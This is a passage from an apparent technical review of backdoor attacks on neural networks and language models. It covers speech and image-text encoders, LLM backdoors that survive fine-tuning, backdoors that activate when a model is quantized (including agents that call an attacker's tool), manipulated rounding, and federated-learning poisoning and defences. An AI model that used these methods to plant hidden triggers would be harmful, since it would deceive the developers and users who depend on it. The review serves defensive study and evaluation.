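The attacker's choice of layer matters because some developers build only on a speech encoder's last layer, while others combine the outputs of all its layers. When Yun and colleagues attacked the last of HuBERT's 12 main layers, transcription failed but the system still identified 74% of speakers correctly, probably because the earlier layers still carried information about the voice. Attacking the fourth layer also corrupts the output of every later layer. But depth doesn't fully explain the results, since attacking layer two or four disrupted transcription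 and attacking layer three had almost no effect.

The attacker needs a fair amount of speech, although it doesn't have to be labelled. The word error rate on triggered speech was 98.4% with about 115 hours, 82% with half as much, and only 25% with a quarter. The transcription results come from retraining on ten hours of labelled speech. If the developer retrains the whole model for much longer, the backdoor weakens.

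Yun and colleagues also adapted POR to speech and tested several settings to find the best one. Both POR and FAB map triggered inputs to a fixed vector. To preserve the model's behavior on clean inputs, POR copies the original model's outputs, while FAB repeats the original training task.

| Attack | Word error, clean speech | Word error, triggered speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 14.4% |
| POR, adapted | 14.2% | 59.4% |
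| FAB | 11.4% | 98.4% |

FAB did better on both measures. The training exercise may give the encoder more freedom to rearrange its features while keeping them useful, but Yun and colleagues leave explaining POR's weakness to later work. The comparison covers only transcription, and Shen and colleagues designed POR for text, so it doesn't show that FAB's approach would be better for language models.

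Everyday triggers such as sirens and barks can activate a backdoor by accident. To prevent this, Yun and colleagues trained a backdoor on a beep followed by a bark. They then measured the word error rate with different sounds.

| Sound added to the speech | Honest encoder | Backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Beep | 13.0% | 11.9% |
| Bark | 18.6% | 14.9% |
| Bark, then beep | 13.8% | 12.5% |
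| Beep, then bark | 14.2% | 81.9% |

The backdoor activated only when the two sounds played in the right order. This requirement addresses accidental activation more convincingly than most physical attacks do, but it makes the attack somewhat weaker than the siren version. The test covered one pair of sounds and one task, using digitally mixed audio. Yun and colleagues tested the simpler siren trigger through real loudspeakers but did not report such a test for the pair.

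### Models that match images with text

*BadCLIP++* again targets chosen classes, but aims to make the backdoor survive when a developer retrains the encoder. The attacker adds a pattern resembling a QR code, covering about 0.5% of the image, to 1,500 of 500,000 training images and inserts a phrase about bananas into their captions. The rest of each caption stays, so the mismatch between image and text is less obvious than if the attacker replaced the whole caption.

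To make the backdoor last, the attacker adjusts the pattern until triggered images have nearly identical features, close to those of real bananas. If $\bar v$ is the average of the triggered images' features and $\bar v^*$ that of real banana pictures, two of the terms to minimise are

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(T(x)) - \bar v\|^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max\big(\|\bar v - \bar v^*\|^2 - \epsilon,\; 0\big)$$

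The first gathers the triggered images into a tight cluster, and the second moves that cluster to within a small distance of the bananas, set by $\epsilon$. Clean retraining that preserves the model's ability to recognise bananas should then also preserve its response to the trigger. An attacker who controls the training can add terms that strengthen the match between triggered images and their captions, and terms that limit changes to weights that matter for clean inputs.

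*BadCLIP++* proves that, under certain conditions, the gradients of clean training and of the backdoor don't oppose each other, so a small step of clean training doesn't weaken the backdoor. The conditions include that the triggered images form a cluster much closer to the target class than other classes are, and that retraining keeps the weights near their released values. The proof therefore doesn't cover a developer who changes the model substantially.

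The experiments compared 13 attacks on CLIP. The table gives the ASR for four of them, including BadCLIP, an earlier attack from the same research group. "New classifier" means a developer kept the encoder frozen and trained one layer on its features.

| Attack | At release | After fine-tuning on clean pairs | New classifier, ImageNet | New classifier, CIFAR-10 | Printed stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
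| BadNets | 97% | 65% | 0.2% | 23% | 18% |
| BadEncoder | 89% | 53% | 1.4% | 4% | 0% |
| BadCLIP | 99% | 93% | 76% | 8% | 0% |
| BadCLIP++ | 100% | 100% | 87% | 48% | 65% |

The fine-tuning results don't depend entirely on the attacker controlling the training. When the attacker only supplied the poisoned data, the ASR after the same fine-tuning was 93%. Data poisoned for one version of CLIP also created backdoors in four other image-text models, with an ASR between 77% and 99%.

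A new classifier weakened the attack more, even though the encoder's weights didn't change. CIFAR-10 has no banana class, and the target there appears to be "dog". A backdoor that imitates one class can't be expected to work equally well for every set of labels, which is the basic weakness of choosing a target class without knowing the later task.

BadEncoder's results in this table are far below the 99% that Jia and colleagues reported for CLIP. They chose reference images that the later classifier recognised, and none of their tasks had ImageNet's thousand classes. These differences may explain part of the gap. Another possible reason is that researchers rarely tune a rival's attack as well as its creators did.

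For the sticker test, the researchers printed each attack's pattern and stuck it on more than ten kinds of object, including fruit, vegetables, dishes and food packets. They photographed these with two phones, varying the angle, distance and lighting. Ordinary errors, such as mistaking other fruit for a banana, probably contribute little to the 65%, because several of the backdoored models scored 0% on this test. The description of the test doesn't give the number of photographs, so the precision of the 65% figure is hard to judge. The paper also reports that its trigger remains sensitive to angle, lighting and partial covering.

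In *BadCLIP++*, one fine-tuning defence lowered the ASR to 96%, and a protective training method lowered it to 0.4% but severely reduced clean accuracy. These results contradict the paper's summary, which says that the ASR stayed above 99.9% under 19 defences.

### Language models retrained more than once

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, also tried to make clean training and the backdoor update the model in the same direction, but by choosing the words of the trigger. In their attack, P-Trojan, the attacker picks a clean task, such as judging film reviews, then searches for a short sequence of words or word fragments that maximises the cosine similarity between the backdoor gradient and the clean gradient. Gradient matching uses the same measure for photographs. P-Trojan computes both gradients with respect to the outputs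 of the model's final layer instead of all the weights, so the search takes much less computation. The attacker then trains the model to answer "sorry, I cannot answer that" whenever the sequence appears at the end of a prompt.

In the smallest model, a trigger made of rare words had a gradient similarity of 0.20, and its ASR fell from 100% to 70% after retraining on clean film reviews. P-Trojan's trigger had a similarity of 0.60, and its ASR stayed at 100%.

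Cui and colleagues then retrained three models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on programming and mathematics as well. P-Trojan's ASR was 99% to 100% after both rounds. They also optimised a comparison trigger solely to make the backdoor easy to learn. Its ASR also started at 100% in every model but ended between 15% and 29%. This is the best evidence that the match between gradients matters, because both triggers came from an automated search and had the same length.

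However, the second round of retraining also included clean film reviews, which developers sometimes mix in so that a model doesn't forget an earlier skill. Without them, the ASR in the largest model fell to 67%, and its accuracy on film reviews fell to 81%. The backdoor lasts while the model keeps the skill the attacker tied it to, so a developer who has no use for that skill and lets the model lose it will also weaken the backdoor.

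The claim that P-Trojan preserves normal performance is also doubtful for the largest model. After both rounds of retraining, that model solved 41% of the mathematics problems, compared with 59% for a model without a backdoor. It solved about 58% when the rounds were reversed, so the loss may depend on the order of training. The models are small by current standards, and Zhan and colleagues' much larger coding model lost most of a backdoor strengthened in a similar way. The ASRs are all whole percentages, which suggests that each was measured on about 100 test prompts.

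The experiments on P-Trojan were also narrower than those on POR or FAB. Cui and colleagues tested the trigger on the task the attacker had prepared it for, after the model had learned other tasks. They didn't test whether the trigger would disrupt the programming or mathematics. The length trigger in *MetaBackdoor*, however, partly carried over from programming instructions to a new task, news classification.

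## Can compressing or installing a model create or activate a backdoor?

Installing a model can change nearly all of its weights, even though the developer wants it to behave as before. The usual reason is quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. A weight in a large language model typically uses 16 bits. Rounding to 8 bits halves the memory the model needs, and rounding to 4 bits halves it again, so the model can run on a laptop or a phone.

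In a simple method, the software picks a step size $s$ for each block of weights and moves every weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of that step:

$$\hat w = s\cdot\text{round}(w/s)$$

An 8-bit format has 256 levels to round to, and a 4-bit format has 16. Suppose the levels are 0.1 apart, and a classifier multiplies each of two features by a weight, adds the results, and gives the target label if the total is above 0.05. The table shows three versions of this classifier on an input where both features equal 1.

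| Model | Weights | Total | Rounded weights | Total after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.24, −0.22 | 0.02 | 0.2, −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Malicious | 0.33, −0.18 | 0.15 | 0.3, −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Disguised | 0.26, −0.24 | 0.02 | 0.3, −0.2 | 0.1 |

The honest and disguised models have nearly the same weights and give the same total at full precision. After rounding, only the disguised one gives the target label, because 0.26 rounds up and 0.24 rounds down. Any first weight between 0.25 and 0.35, with any second weight between −0.25 and −0.15, rounds to the same values as the malicious model's weights. An attacker can therefore start from a malicious model and search those ranges for a model that seems harmless until someone rounds it.

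### Behaviour prepared in the published model

Earlier researchers had used this idea against image classifiers. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models. The attacker trains and publishes the full-precision model but can't alter the quantization software or choose which method a user applies. The attacker first trains the unwanted behaviour into the model, then retrains the model to remove that behaviour at full precision, while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value as in the malicious model. The researchers found weights that met both requirements for several language models, though nothing guarantees that such weights exist.

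The rounding activates this kind of backdoor, so the input needs no trigger. One target was StarCoder-3b, a code-writing model. On tests for four kinds of security flaw, the original model wrote secure code 70.5% of the time. The attacked model did so 82.6% of the time at full precision, but only 2.8% of the time after 8-bit rounding with a common method, LLM.int8(). A developer who compared the two models at full precision might well have chosen the attacked one.

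The strength of the effect depends on the behaviour. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) tested the 2024 attack and a newer one, ACL, on four language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The results are averaged over LLM.int8() and two 4-bit methods, NF4 and FP4, which space their 16 levels differently. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Unwanted behaviour | 2024 attack, full precision | 2024 attack, rounded | ACL, full precision | ACL, rounded |
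|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning McDonald's | 0–1% | 16–38% | 0% | 55–99% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 1–2% | 11–21% | 0–3% | 34–100% |
| Obeying harmful requests | 0% | 82–89% | 0–15% | 88–92% |

ACL is stronger but sometimes hides the behaviour less well. In one case, which Seo and colleagues left out of these averages, the full-precision model already obeyed 67% of harmful requests.

More complicated rounding doesn't prevent the attack. Many people run language models in the GGUF format. Its most popular methods fit the step size to all the weights in a block together, so an attacker can't calculate the exact range for each weight. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) estimated the ranges from the rounding errors instead. They prepared one version of Llama 3.1 8B for nine GGUF formats at once. It wrote secure code 100% of the time at full precision and 11% to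 44% of the time after rounding. The original model wrote secure code 71.5% of the time before rounding. Volunteers often convert models to GGUF and upload the results, so a volunteer could unknowingly activate the backdoor for users who never download the full-precision model.

Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, extended the attack to translation. They trained two models to swap the words for friend and enemy when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian, then hid the behaviour at full precision. They also made two general language models slant political summaries to the right, and measured the change with a separate classifier that scores text from 0 to 1.

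| Model | Measure | Full precision | LLM.int8() | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200-1.3B | Friend-or-foe terms swapped | 0% | 56% | 82% |
| M2M100-1.2B | Friend-or-foe terms swapped | 0% | 83% | 85% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Shift to the right | 0 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Shift to the right | 0 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The translation results are convincing evidence that the attack can work, since a model without a backdoor would rarely swap "friendly" and "hostile" by accident. However, a language model generated both the training and the test messages from the same templates, which probably made the swap easier to learn. Each result comes from a single run.

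The political results are harder to interpret. The shift at full precision is zero by definition, because the study measures the shift from that point. To hide the right-wing slant, Dardini and colleagues retrained the models on left-wing text, so part of the shift after rounding may be the loss of a left-wing slant. They also don't report how much rounding shifts the score of an unattacked model.

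### When the user chooses another method

An attacker who publishes a model for strangers has to guess how they will quantize it. Dardini and colleagues tested a wrong guess by preparing each model for LLM.int8() and then rounding it in other ways. They report the share of the attack that survives,

$$T = \frac{\text{attack strength with the method the user chose}}{\text{attack strength with the method the attacker expected}}$$

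For NLLB, the share of swapped terms was 84% with the expected method, 46% with NF4 and 5% with FP4, so $T$ was 0.55 for NF4 and 0.06 for FP4. Both are 4-bit methods, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine whether an attack carries over. For M2M100, the share fell from 86% to about 6% with either method. NF4 removed the right-wing slant from both political models, and FP4 left a trace of it only in Gemma.

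A fourth method, which the paper labels INT4, gave the same value of $T$ as FP4 to three decimal places for all four models. Two different methods are unlikely to match this closely, so both tests may have used the same rounding. NLLB's 84% with LLM.int8() differs from the 56% in the main experiment, and the paper doesn't explain why.

The attack's success also depends on which weights the attacker retrains. When the attacker left NLLB's word-representation and output layers out of the second round of training, the share of swapped terms with NF4 rose from 46% to 72%. In M2M100, the same change raised it only from 5% to 7%. Quantizing with an unusual method therefore gives some protection, but a user can't tell in advance how much.

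The GGUF experiment shows that an attacker can also prepare for several methods at once. Some methods are hard to attack even when the attacker expects them. GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for errors in those it has already rounded, so changing one weight can alter how others round. When Egashira and colleagues aimed their 2025 attack at GPTQ, the share of secure code fell from 96% at full precision to 43% after rounding, but mentions of McDonald's rose only from 0.5% to 1.1%.

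Small random changes to the weights before rounding can also disrupt the preparation. In the worked example, lowering the disguised model's first weight from 0.26 to 0.24 makes it round to 0.2, and the target label disappears. Such changes didn't stop a newer attack that Seo and colleagues tested, which adds a few very large weights. The largest weight in a block sets the step size, so adding a very large one makes the steps too coarse for the other weights, many of which round to zero. Where this attack worked, the unwanted behaviour appeared 68% of the time after ordinary rounding and 59% of the time when random changes were made before rounding.

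### Manipulated rounding

An attacker who controls the quantization software can put a backdoor into an honest model. If the software rounds the honest model's first weight up to 0.3 instead of down to 0.2, the total in the worked example becomes 0.1 and the model gives the target label. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, built an attack on this principle, QURA. For each weight, the software chooses between the level below and the level above:

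$$\hat w = s\cdot\big(\lfloor w/s\rfloor + r\big), \qquad r \in \{0,1\}$$

Here $\lfloor w/s\rfloor$ is $w/s$ rounded down. The attacker might plant the code in an open-source library, run a dishonest conversion service, or work for an honest one. They don't need to take part in training or see the user's data, but their code uses the calibration data, a few hundred unlabelled examples that users commonly supply to help the software set the rounding. QURA adds a trigger to copies of these examples and calculates which choice of $r$ for each weight would move the model's output on them towards the target label. It makes that choice for the weights where it doesn't hurt accuracy and for a small share of those where it does, and rounds the rest to preserve accuracy.

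The next table gives some of the results for image and text classifiers. Each accuracy column shows clean accuracy after ordinary rounding, then after manipulated rounding. The second column shows the baseline, which is the trigger's effect on the original full-precision model.

| Model and data | Baseline | 4-bit accuracy | 4-bit ASR | 8-bit accuracy | 8-bit ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2% | 91.6% → 91.4% | 88% | 92.1% → 88.9% | 35% |
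| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 1% | 53.0% → 53.4% | 78% | 53.4% → 20.5% | 95% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0% | 64.1% → 63.2% | 100% | 65.4% → 65.0% | 84% |
| ViT, Tiny-ImageNet | 31% | 67.5% → 73.2% | 100% | 73.7% → 74.7% | 98% |
| BERT, film reviews | 10% | 90.8% → 90.8% | 85% | 90.3% → 63.3% | 71% |

At 4 bits, the attack usually succeeds and reduces accuracy only slightly. At 8 bits, the levels are about 16 times closer together, so choosing the wrong level changes a weight much less. The software therefore has to sacrifice accuracy on more of the weights, and in some cases any user would notice the damage. ViT, a transformer-based image model, is an exception because the attack works on it at both precisions.

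The image triggers are squares with a pattern that the software computes to push even the original model towards the target label. This helps explain the 31% baseline for ViT. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, a square of the same size without a computed pattern reached an ASR of only 3%. As with the latent backdoor of Yao and colleagues, the attacker cannot freely choose what the trigger looks like.

Chen and colleagues say earlier attackers needed to control both the training and the quantization. That isn't true of the 2024 attack on language models, whose attacker needs the model but never touches the quantization software. Chen and colleagues' attacker needs only the software.

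A user who keeps the full-precision model can check whether many weights have moved to the farther of their two nearest levels, a sign of manipulated rounding. But some legitimate methods also choose the farther level for certain weights to improve accuracy. Repeating the conversion with a trusted copy of the software and comparing the two files may be more reliable. Neither check helps if the publisher prepared the model for the attack, because untampered software then rounds every weight correctly.

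### Changes to stored weights

An attacker who can write to a user's device can change the model after installation, whether or not anyone has quantized it. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a simple way to do this, the subnet replacement attack. Each layer of an image network contains many parallel channels, each of which looks for a different feature. The attacker trains a tiny separate network, often only one channel wide, to output about 0 for ordinary images and a large number, such as 20, for images with the trigger. They overwrite one channel in each layer with this network, cut its connections to the other channels, and add its output to the score for the target label:

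$$z_t(x) = z_t^{\text{rest}}(x) + b(x), \qquad b(x)\approx 0, \quad b(T(x))\approx 20$$

Here $z_t$ is the score for the target label, $z_t^{\text{rest}}$ is what the remaining channels contribute to it, and $b$ is the output of the tiny network. A triggered image gets such a high score for the target label that the other channels hardly matter.

Earlier attacks on stored weights had to analyse the victim's own model to find the best weights to change. In the attack by Qi and colleagues, the attacker needs only to know the network's design and have some similar images, and can prepare replacement weights in advance that work on every model with that design. For VGG-16, the replacement made up less than 0.05% of the network.

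The network loses whatever the overwritten channels did. Each figure in the next table is the median of ten attempts. The median ASR was above 99% for every network.

| Network | Clean accuracy lost, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy lost, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.2 points | 1.3 points |
| Wide-ResNet-40 | 0.6 points | Not tested |
| ResNet-110 (CIFAR-10), ResNet-101 (ImageNet) | 3.5 points | 5.7 points |
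| MobileNet-V2 | 9.4 points | 13.6 points |

The paper's introduction mentions an accuracy loss of 0.02% for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, which is much smaller than the median loss. Wide networks lose little because many of their channels are redundant. Each channel matters more in MobileNet-V2, a compact network for phones, and its owner would probably notice the loss of nine points or more. This difference fits Manoj and Blum's result that a backdoor needs spare capacity. The replaced channels also responded to real triggers in a few example photographs.

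Later attacks make much smaller changes, and one that Abbasi and colleagues describe flips a single bit. Such small changes can be harder to spot, but the attacker usually needs access to the weights to find the right bit. QURA hides its changes among those that quantization makes anyway. Egashira and colleagues (2025) mention that other researchers have put backdoors into the compiler, the software that translates a model for a particular device.

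A user can detect an altered file by computing a short fingerprint of it, called a hash, and comparing it with the one the publisher gives. But Qi and colleagues also replaced the channels while a program was loading the model into memory. This left the file on disk unchanged, so checking its hash would not reveal the attack.

### Testing the installed version

A test of the full-precision model can't show how the rounded one behaves, so developers need to test the exact version that people will use. Dardini and colleagues note that this would have exposed the unwanted behaviour in all their experiments. The test also has to use the same settings, not just the same file. In *AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026), two servers loaded identical files of a nine-billion-parameter model. The server that ran it at 16 bits behaved normally, but the one that rounded it with NF4 during loading activated the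 backdoor on every attempt. Developers therefore have to repeat the tests whenever they change the quantization method or update the software that performs it.

The tests also have to measure more than overall quality. When quantized with NF4, M2M100 swapped 85% of the friend-or-foe terms, but its score on a standard measure of translation quality fell only from 33.4 to 31.3. A developer who checked only that score might have accepted the drop as a normal effect of quantization.

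The hardest backdoor to find needs both rounding and a trigger in the input. Liu and Yan built such backdoors into six agent models, which carry out tasks by calling other software. In one task, a particular phrase made the agent call a reporting tool of the attacker's choice. Across the six models and three tasks, the ASR was 0% at full precision. After rounding, the highest ASR among three methods ranged from 76% to 100%, so the typical rate is somewhat lower.

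The rounded agents never called the attacker's tool without the phrase, so testing the installed version on ordinary requests would have found nothing. If a trigger occurs in one request out of 10,000, a test with 1,000 random requests has about a 90% chance of missing it. Liu and Yan suggest running the same requests at full precision and after rounding, and investigating any difference, but this works only if some of the requests contain the trigger. Inspecting the weights doesn't solve the problem either, because the statistics Liu and Yan checked, such as how many weights lie close to a rounding boundary, matched the original model's to three or four significant figures.

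Comparing the two versions can also miss manipulated rounding, because a model converted by QURA can be as accurate on clean inputs as one converted without manipulated rounding. The comparison also can't detect changes made to the stored weights after the test.

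## How does a backdoor enter a model trained jointly by many participants?

Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with its owners. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) gives Google's phone keyboard and Apple's Siri as examples. Each phone trains the model on its own text or speech and sends only the resulting changes to a server. An attacker who controls a phone can therefore send a malicious change without anyone seeing the poisoned data, but the server combines it with many changes from honest participants.

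### How averaging dilutes an attack

In each round, the server sends out the current weights $w$. Each of the $n$ participants trains on their own data and returns an update $u_i$, the change that training made to the weights. The usual method, federated averaging, then computes

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

Suppose one of 100 participants is malicious, and their backdoor works only if a certain weight, now 0.50, exceeds 1.0. The attacker trains on poisoned data until their own copy of the weight is 1.50, and sends an update of +1.00. If the 99 honest updates don't change this weight, averaging all 100 updates gives a new value of $0.50 + 1.00/100 = 0.51$, and the backdoor doesn't work.

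Repeating the attack may not help the attacker. If each honest participant's training moves the weight a tenth of the way back to 0.50, the weight levels off at about 0.59, however many rounds the attacker joins.

In large systems, only some of the participants train in each round. If the server picks ten of the 100 at random, the attacker takes part in about one round in ten and supplies a tenth of the average in those rounds.

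### Enlarging the update

The attacker's simplest way to overcome dilution is to multiply the malicious update by the number of participants. In the example, an update of +100 moves the weight to $0.50 + 100/100 = 1.50$ in a single round. Multiplying the update to every weight in this way replaces the shared model with the attacker's if the honest updates roughly cancel out, as they do when training is nearly finished.

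*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced this attack and called it model replacement. One attacker taking part in a single round gave the shared model a backdoor with an attack success rate of 100%. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, an attacker needed to control only eight of them to reach a 50% success rate, compared with 400 for an attacker who only poisoned data.

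Many of their triggers were features that inputs already had, such as a racing stripe on a car, so nobody had to alter the images. They also showed how to make the attacker's update less conspicuous by adding a term to the loss that penalises whatever the server's checks measure.

### Splitting the trigger

Xie and colleagues proposed the distributed backdoor attack in 2020. Their trigger consists of four short bars in the corner of an image. Each of four malicious participants trains on images with only one of the bars. The attacker later shows the finished model all four. Xie and colleagues reported that this attack was stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect than one attacker using the whole trigger.

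That comparison splits the trigger but also raises the number of attackers from one to four. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, reviewed 19 papers on such attacks and found none that gave the same attackers the whole trigger. They then made the missing comparison in 875 simulated training runs on image classifiers, mostly with 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. Within each set of runs, they kept the data and the order of participants the same and compared three attacks: one attacker with the whole trigger, four attackers with the whole trigger, and four attackers with one piece each.

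Using several attackers with the same trigger instead of one raised the ASR in every run, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the ASR by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally. Lian and colleagues also recreated the original experiment with enlarged updates. A hundred rounds after the attack, the split trigger retained 8.5 points more ASR than a single attacker who had attacked once, much as Xie and colleagues had reported. But four attackers with the whole trigger retained 22.8 points more, and a single attacker who attacked four times came within 6.1 points of them.

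Splitting the trigger helped when the pieces were far apart. With the pieces in the four corners of the image, splitting raised the ASR after 100 honest rounds by 16.6 points on one CIFAR-10 network and 10.0 on another. With the original compact layout, it lowered the ASR by 9.6 and 16.5 points. The researchers added the corner tests after seeing the main results, and each setting had only five runs, so the size of this benefit is less certain than the effect of adding attackers.

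The backdoor in the split models didn't require the complete trigger either. Their best single piece typically had 86% of the whole trigger's ASR, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. An attacker could therefore use just one piece, but each piece might also activate the backdoor by accident.

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, found that splitting the trigger weakened the attack when the server picked participants at random. With 10% of participants malicious, the split trigger had an ASR of 38% on CIFAR-10, compared with 58% for a whole trigger. On handwritten characters, the figures were 0.2% and 65%. They attribute this to a lack of coordination, since the original experiments had put all four attackers in the same rounds. The attackers may also have trained too little. Lian and colleagues saw similar failures on small networks, which disappeared when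 the malicious participants trained for longer in each round.

### How long the backdoor lasts

Federated training often continues after the model is in use, and an attacker may control a device for only part of that time. A high ASR during the attack is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor will work in the model people use later. In the example, the enlarged update set the weight to 1.50. If each round of honest training removes a tenth of the weight's remaining distance from 0.50, the weight falls below 1.0 after seven rounds and the backdoor stops working. Retraining can similarly weaken a backdoor in a downloaded model, but in federated training the honest training resumes as soon as the attacker leaves.

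Durability is therefore the main measure in this setting. Zhang and colleagues define a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attacker leaves for which the attack success rate stays above a threshold, usually 50%. Lian and colleagues found that 12 of the 19 papers they examined reported no results from a period when only honest participants were training the model.

Neurotoxin, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, is designed to put the backdoor in weights that honest training is unlikely to overwrite. A small share of the weights accounts for most of the change in a typical round. The attacker finds the weights that changed most in the shared model's previous round, leaves them alone, and trains the backdoor into the others. In a test on predicting the next word in Reddit posts, an ordinary backdoor's attack success rate fell below 50% after 11 rounds, while Neurotoxin's stayed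 above 50% for 67 rounds.

Later studies have not consistently found this advantage. In *BackFed*, the advantage depended on whether the malicious participants all had the same data. When their data differed, they avoided different weights, and their combined update overlapped more with honest training. Lian and colleagues' version of Neurotoxin did worse than a plain attack, although they say it may have been less well tuned than the original.

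How long a backdoor lasts also depends on the attack's schedule and the server's settings. *BackFed* reports that when the server applies only a small part of each average update, a backdoor takes longer to enter the model and longer to disappear. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), the attack success rate took 53 rounds to settle below 25% after continuous poisoning, and 250 after occasional, gradual poisoning. A backdoor with a success rate below 25% is weak, however, and ordinary errors could account for some of its successes.

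### Triggers fitted to the shared model

The most durable recent attacks also adjust the trigger. In *SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the attacker downloads the current shared model and searches for a faint pattern $\delta$ that already pushes it towards the target label $t$. If $p_t(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to $t$, the main term to minimise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_t(x+\delta)\big]$$

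The attacker then trains their own copy of the model to give images with the pattern the same features as real images of the target class, as in the latent backdoor of Yao and colleagues. The honest participants' training should preserve those features.

In simulations with 100 participants, SPA ran for 100 rounds. With one malicious participant, its attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.9%, compared with 67% for a plain backdoor. With three malicious participants, the rate stayed above 90% for more than 900 honest rounds, until the experiment ended. A3FL, an earlier attack that also optimises its trigger, lasted about as long, so SPA's large advantage is over attacks with fixed triggers.

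Much of this durability may come from a baseline effect of the trigger rather than from the poisoning. When Zhu and colleagues left out the search for a pattern, the ASR was 68%, almost the same as for the plain backdoor. They say the pattern exploits a weakness already in the shared model, and honest training has no particular reason to remove that weakness. *BackFed* measured this effect for another attack, IBA, whose optimised trigger had an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker sent any malicious updates. The main SPA experiments don't measure this baseline, so the full 90% can't be counted as a lasting backdoor.

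An attacker who wants an ordinary object as the trigger can't optimise its pixels in this way. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) used an image-editing model to alter photographs, putting sunglasses on faces and a small blue cap above a stop sign. Two of the eight participants were malicious and took part in every round. With plain averaging, the ASR was 81% to 92% for the sunglasses, depending on the network, and 100% for the cap. These figures were measured over the last ten rounds of training, while the attackers were still taking part, so they don't measure how long the backdoor would last after the attackers left. The test images were also edited, so the study doesn't show how well real sunglasses or a real cap would work.

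### What the server can do

A server can shrink any update that exceeds a set length. With a limit of 1, the attacker's +100 becomes +1, and averaging dilutes it as before. The server can also combine updates in a way that limits the effect of extreme values, such as taking the median for each weight or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Or it can discard whole updates that look unusual. Krum, for example, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours.

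*BackFed* tested these defences on CIFAR-10 with 10% of participants malicious. The table gives the ASR for enlarged updates in a single round, for normal-sized updates sent repeatedly, and for repeated updates with A3FL's optimised trigger.

| Server's method | Enlarged, one round | Normal size, repeated | Optimised trigger, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99% | 58% | 97% |
| Size limit | 0% | 49% | 90% |
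| Trimmed mean | 1% | 83% | 100% |
| Median | 50% | 60% | 99% |
| Krum | 76% | 5% | 32% |

Limiting the size of updates or using a trimmed mean stops the original model-replacement attack but does little against patient attackers whose updates look normal. Krum stops the patient attackers but does little against model replacement, because the enlarged updates are far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum may pick one of them. IBA had an attack success rate of 100% against all of these methods.

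Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, explain this pattern by the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one:

$$\delta = \big\|\,\mathbb{E}[\bar u_{\text{honest}}] - \mathbb{E}[\bar u_{\text{malicious}}]\,\big\|$$

Size limits, robust averaging and outlier removal work when this distance is above some value $\delta_1$. Retraining the shared model on a little clean data works when the distance is below some value $\delta_2$, because a slight change is easy to undo. A server that uses only one kind of defence is therefore always open to attack at the distances that defence doesn't cover. Combining both kinds covers every distance if the two ranges overlap, but if $\delta_2$ is less than $\delta_1$, an attacker can aim between them.

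They tested this with 20 participants and a deliberately powerful attacker who knew the server's method and saw every honest update before sending their own. They counted a defence as broken when the attack success rate exceeded 50%. FLAME and Multi-Metrics use more elaborate methods to remove outliers, and FLAME also limits the size of updates and adds noise.

| Defence | Attackers needed to break it | With retraining added |
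|---|---|---|
| Retraining alone | 1 (ASR 87%) | – |
| Size limit | 1 (90%) | Broken by 4 (68%) |
| Krum | 1 (97%) | Held against 8 (27%) |
| Median of group averages | 2 (100%) | Broken by 2 (85%) |
| FLAME | 2 (56%) | Held against 8 (14%) |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 (99%) | Held against 8 (36%) |

The results are strong evidence that one kind of defence isn't enough, but weaker evidence that a combination is. Fenaux and colleagues call the three successful combinations "undefeated", but the attack success rate against them was still 14% to 36%, and 36% is useful to an attacker who can try more than once. Most older attacks had a success rate of only 3% to 4% against the same combinations, so ordinary errors explain little of the higher rates. The combinations also reduced clean accuracy from about 84% to between 75% and 80%.

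The overlap between the ranges is also a conjecture. The attacks in the last column were designed to beat the first defence, on the argument that the best attack on it is also the best attack on the combination. The argument fails if a better attack on the combination exists. Fenaux and colleagues didn't test SPA or A3FL, and retraining on clean data might not remove a pattern that exploits a weakness of honest models.

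The combinations also need clean data and access to each participant's update, which a server may not have. Fenaux and colleagues gave the server 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training data, which could come from volunteers or a trusted participant. Removing outliers requires the server to see each update, but updates can leak private data, so many schemes use secure aggregation, a form of encryption that reveals only their total. A size limit can be enforced under secure aggregation, because participants can prove cryptographically that their updates are small enough, but it was among the defences that failed.

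### How many participants an attacker could control

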